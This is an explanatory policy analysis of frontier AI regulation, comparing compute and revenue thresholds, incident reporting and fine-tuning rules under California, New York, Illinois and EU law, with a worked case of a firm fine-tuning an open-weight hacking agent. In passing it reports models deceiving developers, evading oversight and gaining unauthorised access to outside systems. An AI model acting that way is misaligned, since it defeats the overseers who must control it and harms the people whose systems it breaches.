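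Control tests can't combine the spending of companies that really are independent. Suppose one company runs the pretraining for a model, a second fine-tunes it and a third does the reinforcement learning, and each spends $700 million. None crosses a $1 billion threshold, although the model cost $2.1 billion. Appenzeller and Perault say developers increasingly divide training this way. Doing it only to avoid the law would be risky, because each company would have to trust the others with its secrets. A statute could add up all spending on a jointly developed model, but then regulators would again have to decide what counts as one model.

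A company can also drop out of coverage while still holding its dangerous models. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, a developer that spent $2 billion in 2027 and nothing afterwards would leave the regime at the start of 2029, even if its models' weights were still on its servers. A duty to guard weights should last as long as the company holds them.

### When dangerous models become cheap

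Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about small developers than about splitting. They concede that regulating large developers might be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread so widely that models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They think it would still be necessary, because the leading companies would be the first to encounter new dangers, such as an agent that deceives its developer during training.

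They admit that they have no very good answer to the remaining risk. They think a second company-based regime could work if only a manageable number of smaller firms had the dangerous models, but doubt that this would last. Strict limits on possessing and using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They most firmly support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

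This concession matters because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. A law with a $1 billion threshold could cover the first company to build a dangerous capability and miss another that copies it for less money the following year. In its April 2025 comments, the Institute for Law & AI preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level thresholds. But a compute threshold alone would also miss the small laboratory in the table, which is below 10^26 FLOP.

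A law could at least let officials lower its thresholds. The FRONTIER Act requires a review every two years but allows officials only to raise the thresholds. If much cheaper models became dangerous, the Act would not cover the companies making them until Congress passed another law. Anthropic recommends a review at least once a year and says that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense.

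### Foreign developers and open weights

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition would cover foreign and American companies equally, but would be harder to enforce abroad. A foreign developer with many American customers could lose sales if it doesn't comply, while one that only posts weights online may have no office, staff or revenue in the United States. Regulators would struggle to check a research budget in China, and a threshold in dollars could miss a company that pays lower salaries or gets its computing power from the state. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists developers from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Canada, but none from China, so voluntary policies don't fill this gap.

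A spending trigger applies equally to open and closed developers, so a company such as Meta would owe the same duties whether or not it published its weights. Publishing a powerful model would probably count as a major decision that the company had to disclose. The FRONTIER Act explicitly gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

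A spending threshold would mostly exclude small groups that publish models. That seems right for EleutherAI, whose open Pythia models are far from the frontier. But someone who strips the safeguards from a published frontier model may spend almost nothing, and volunteers who pool their chips may never form an organisation whose spending a regulator could add up. The threshold would cover only the large developer that trained the original weights.

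## What current laws attach duties to, with one case run through them

The four main frontier AI laws enacted so far, in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, all start from training compute rather than research spending, despite compute's weaknesses as a measure of danger. The three states then use revenue to decide which developers have the most duties. Small differences in wording determine whether a company that changes or runs somebody else's model has any duties.

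### California's two tiers

Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, sets out duties for two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

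Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

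Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, judge their safeguards, protect unreleased weights and use outside assessors. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments and their results.

The risk in question is limited to single incidents in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

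California lets each company choose its own risk thresholds and safeguards instead of setting a maximum level of risk. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework, so a company that makes vague promises is less exposed to penalties than one that makes precise ones. The penalty section names only large developers, so a smaller one that skipped its transparency report would break the law without facing that fine.

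Under California's statute, a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party. Access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model does not count, so the developer would not have been deploying Mythos 5 when AISI ran it without its usual filters.

Large developers have separate duties for internal use. Their frameworks must cover it, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

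California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out much of what went wrong in 2026. It covers theft of weights, tampering with weights, and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. None of the companies reported injuries from the break-ins that summer. Unless a model had deceived its developer in that way, California would not have required a report, however much compute the model took to train.

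The framework also applies only to a company's "frontier models". The statute combines a company trigger with a model trigger, and each model has to meet its own test, so a developer that has met both triggers with one model can still leave out its smaller models below the threshold. This could be a serious gap, because Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in the disclosure that IT之家 reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train.

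### New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one core template. New York's legislature initially departed from it by using compute to define large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a later amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

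The amended New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and deployment are almost word for word California's. It differs mainly in these respects:

- A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of its approach.
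- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred or have good reason to believe it.
- Large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules.
- The law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

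The power to write rules may matter most. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions, but New York's office could require more information about incidents without new legislation.

The strongest check is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

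The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, including the internal controls meant to make the framework work. It doesn't directly determine whether a model is safe, so an auditor could find that a company had faithfully followed a weak framework. An audit is still better than relying on the company's own account, especially for internal use, which customers never see.

The framework duty in Illinois also begins in 2028, but large developers must file identifying statements from 1 January 2027. The deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, as in New York. Illinois reserves regulation of frontier models to the state, so its cities can't add their own rules.

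### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the states', and it has no revenue test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply the AI Act. The Act places its strictest duties for models on the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A provider is a company or person that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

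A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their compute use in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins. The duty to notify can therefore arise before the weights exist.

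The provider can use evidence such as benchmark scores to argue that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced. It can't argue that good safeguards take the model out of the category, because the Commission views safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same weights, so stronger filters would not give Fable a lower classification than Mythos.

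The guidelines also address when an update becomes a new model. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and any changes the provider makes later are part of the same model. A company that releases a model in January and trains it further in March must keep its risk assessment up to date throughout, but it doesn't need to decide whether the March version is new.

Internal use counts as placing a model on the market when it is essential to providing a product or service to others, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The provider's duties would seem to extend to the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in if it came from the same pretraining run as a model already on sale in the EU, but the exclusion might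 leave it out if it came from a new run.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission gained its enforcement powers, including the power to fine, a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to delay the separate duties for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, notes that they rolled back nothing already in force, so the model rules still apply. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the EU's AI Office now has exclusive oversight of most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. This exclusive oversight does not cover an agent built on an unrelated company's model.

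### When a modifier becomes a provider

Anyone can download and change an open-weight model, so the Commission had to decide when the person who changes it takes on a provider's duties. In general, they do if the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's working criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

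The Commission chose a fraction because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. The approximation used earlier, C ≈ 6 × N × D, makes the effect clear. If the original developer trained N parameters on D tokens and the modifier trains all of them on D′ more, the parameters cancel:

(6 × N × D′) / (6 × N × D) = D′ / D

The criterion therefore amounts roughly to whether the modifier used more than a third as much data as the original developer. This is fair to large and small models alike, but it is poor at detecting dangerous changes, because light fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original data.

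A modifier who can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This is stricter than the main criterion for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. If the original took 10^26 operations, a modifier who knows that figure can use ten times as much compute before becoming a provider as one who doesn't.

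Anyone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify the European Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects this only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines say that few modifications are currently large enough to meet the criterion, which they describe as mainly forward-looking.

The criterion also seems easy to avoid if unrelated companies split the work. Three firms could each add 6 × 10^24 operations in turn to a model originally trained with 2 × 10^25. Together they would nearly double its training compute, but each would add less than a third of the original amount. The Commission could apply its general test instead, but it would have to show which firm caused the significant change.

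When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the developer may still count as the one modifying it. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor. This makes sense, because the developer can refuse a fine-tuning job or inspect the result, which it can't do after publishing the weights.

### The four laws compared

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
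|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Training a model with over 10^26 operations | The same | The same total, with different wording about who used it | Placing a systemic-risk model on the market; presumed above 10^25 |
| Who owes the fullest duties | Frontier developers with over $500m in revenue | The same | The same | The provider, whatever its revenue |
| What they must examine | Catastrophic risk, using thresholds they choose | The same | The same, plus an annual compliance audit from 2028 | Systemic risk, throughout the model's life |
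| Internal use | In large developers' frameworks and regular summaries | The same | The same, with frameworks from 2028 | If essential to a service for others, or if it affects people's rights |
| Modifying another company's model | Covered if the modifier itself used enough compute | The same | Unclear | Usually covered above a third of the original compute |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Required for serious incidents |
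| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages from January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

All four laws put the duty on whoever trains a model or offers it to others. None has a separate trigger for building a powerful agent from weights that someone else trained.

### A small firm and an open-weight model

Suppose a security firm with $40 million in yearly revenue downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. It fine-tunes the model for hacking with another 3 × 10^24 operations and builds a scaffold that runs 200 copies of the model at once. It uses the agents only in-house, to look for weaknesses in its own network. Assume the firm has no affiliates, it works in all three states and the EU, and the New York and Illinois laws have taken effect.

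The states count the original training and the fine-tuning together:

(2 × 10^25) + (3 × 10^24) = 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

All three laws cover only models whose training compute is "greater than 10^26" operations. This model's total is less than a quarter of that, so neither the firm nor the original developer has any duties for it under the state laws. The number of copies the firm runs, here 200, makes no difference because running a model doesn't add to its training compute.

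If the original developer placed the model on the EU market, it must evaluate the model and reduce its risks, even if the developer is based outside the EU. The Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk because training it took more than 10^25 operations. Publishing the weights under a free licence does not remove these duties, since the exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk.

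The firm used 15 per cent as much compute as the original developer, well short of a third:

(3 × 10^24) / (2 × 10^25) = 0.15

It is therefore unlikely to become the model's provider. Even if it didn't know and couldn't estimate the original figure, it would be just under the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24.

The Commission could argue that hacking skill is the kind of capability that creates systemic risk, and that 15 per cent is enough to change it. This argument has some force, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the general test expressly mentions risk. But the Commission has told modifiers that they will become providers only in exceptional cases, so it would be hard to fault this firm for relying on the one-third figure.

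The in-house use would matter if the fine-tuning were large enough. The firm's testing of its own office network probably isn't essential to a service for anyone else, so the firm would not have placed the modified model on the market. If it used the same agents to test customers' networks, it would probably have placed the model on the market, even if no customer had access to it.

A term in the original developer's licence could matter more than any of this. Suppose the developer supplied the model only outside the EU, and the licence clearly ruled out use in the EU. Under the guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a system and "puts it into service in the Union" should count as the model's provider. EU law counts a company's own use of a system as putting it into service, so the small firm could take on the duties for a systemic-risk model by running its agents in an EU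 office, even without fine-tuning.

### A larger original model

Now suppose the original model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and everything else stays the same. The fine-tuned version totals 1.23 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model in all three states. The original developer becomes a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report, because releasing weights makes them available to others for "use, modification, copying". If its revenue is above $500 million, it must also have a framework, though this requirement doesn't start in Illinois until 2028.

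The original developer might even have to consider firms like this one. California defines catastrophic risk to include foreseeable risks from a developer's deployment of a model, and deployment includes making the model available for modification. So a large developer that publishes weights should arguably assess what happens when somebody fine-tunes them for hacking. This is probably the most effective duty any state law applies to this case, but the developer can't recall the weights after release.

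California defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model for which "the person has used", or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. New York uses the same words. The security firm itself used only 3 × 10^24 operations, 3 per cent of the threshold. On the natural reading of those words, the firm is not a frontier developer in either state, even though the model it made is a frontier model.

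California's Attorney General could argue that the technical definition also counts the original training run. That argument is weak because it would make the reference to what "the person has used" almost redundant. Even a company with $50 billion in revenue would have no duties under California's framework rules if it fine-tuned another company's frontier model and had trained none of its own.

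Illinois left those words out. Its definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. The firm is covered if it is training a frontier model and the computing power includes the original run, but not if the phrase refers only to the compute the firm used in its own training. The first reading fits the text slightly better, since the definition of a frontier model expressly adds later fine-tuning to the earlier run. But if legislators had meant to depart from California on such an important point, they could have said so more plainly.

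Even on the broader reading, the firm would have few duties while it kept the model in-house. It would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and protect safety staff who raise concerns. Its revenue is too low for it to need a framework or an audit, and the main penalty section names only large developers. If one of the 200 agents broke into a stranger's network and nobody was hurt, the firm would probably not have to report it. For a company with over $500 million in revenue, the need for an annual audit would depend on which reading applied.

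The New York and Illinois laws share another drafting problem. Their clauses penalizing a missing identifying statement apply to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines. Read alone, those clauses could cover the security firm as an operator. But the rest of each section requires the statement only from large frontier developers, so the firm should not face the penalty.

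The larger original moves the firm further from coverage in the EU:

(3 × 10^24) / (1.2 × 10^26) = 0.025

The firm would now have to use more than 4 × 10^25 operations to become a provider under the main criterion, six times as much as before. So the change that may bring the firm under Illinois law also makes the EU less likely to regulate it, even though the model it starts from is probably more capable.

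### Public release

Finally, suppose the firm offers its hacking agent to the public. This greatly increases the hazard, since people with no interest in defence can now use it. But release affects the firm's legal duties only in some versions of the case:

| Original model and use | California and New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25, in-house | Nothing | Nothing | No model duties |
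| 2 × 10^25, released | Nothing | Nothing | No model duties; tell users they are dealing with AI |
| 1.2 × 10^26, in-house | Probably nothing | Possibly incident reports and staff protections | No model duties |
| 1.2 × 10^26, released | Probably nothing | Possibly a transparency report as well | No model duties; tell users they are dealing with AI |

The EU column assumes that the original developer did not exclude the EU from its licence. Illinois is the only state where release could matter, and only for the larger original model. In that case, the firm would have to publish the same basic facts as any other small frontier developer, but not a summary of its risk assessments. It would disclose that the agent was meant for security testing, but wouldn't have to show that it had tested the agent for misuse.

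The duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI applies to companies that provide AI systems, so releasing the agent would trigger it, but publishing the fine-tuned weights alone would not. Mayer Brown reports that new Commission guidelines broaden the duty for agents. Under them, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, and its designer must make it do so by default wherever contact with people is reasonably likely. This could constrain a hacking tool, because an agent that sends staff fake emails to see who clicks on them would have trouble doing its job if it made these disclosures each time.

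The Act's high-risk duties could also apply from December 2027 if the firm advertised a general-purpose agent without clearly excluding uses such as hiring. However, those duties would be an indirect way to control a hacking tool.

More fine-tuning would affect the firm's position more than release does. In the EU, raising the fine-tuning of the smaller model from 3 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^24 operations would take the firm past the one-third threshold, and releasing the result would then make it the provider of a systemic-risk model. To reach California's threshold, the firm would have to use about 33 times as much compute as it did. Its duties would not change under any of these laws if it instead gave its agents better tools or twenty times as long to work, although AISI found that a larger token budget greatly extends the hacking tasks a model can complete.

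### Proposals and voluntary commitments

The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is pending in committee. It would not cover the firm in any version of the case, because a company with $40 million in revenue would spend far less on AI development than the bill's threshold.

Australia has announced its own obligations, but the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty for a firm that has not signed it.

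### California's first year

Two other large states copied Senate Bill 53, which is the clearest sign of its influence. Its effect on safety is much harder to measure. The legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and said it aimed to make reporting consistent and sufficient. A published framework is therefore weak evidence that the law changed what a company does.

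*Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey's assessment for the American Enterprise Institute in autumn 2026, supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Bailey thinks the laws hold developers to their safety commitments. This is a good argument for letting companies choose their own methods, and California's ability to fine a company for breaking its own framework gives those commitments legal force.

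The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer, also treats the law as a first step but puts more emphasis on checking what companies say. California trusts developers to design their own precautions and disclose evidence about them, while public bodies verify the claims. The report recommends that the state strengthen arrangements for evaluating models, improve information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

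The two reports agree on where to start and differ mainly in emphasis. Bailey mainly warns against fixing detailed rules too early. Singer and the other Carnegie writers share that worry but also warn that delay could leave society exposed, and they point out that models have now found unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The incidents of 2026 favour the Carnegie emphasis. A developer can comply fully with California's incident rule without ever reporting a break-in that injures nobody.

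Some of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the result. One of its writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and co-wrote the main argument for company-based regulation, is now at OpenAI. The report discloses all of this. The moves show how few people have the expertise to check frontier developers from outside, though they don't show that the report's advice is wrong.

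More than a year after the law passed, the Carnegie paper still lists basic matters among the choices California faces in implementing it: which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't count them. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold.
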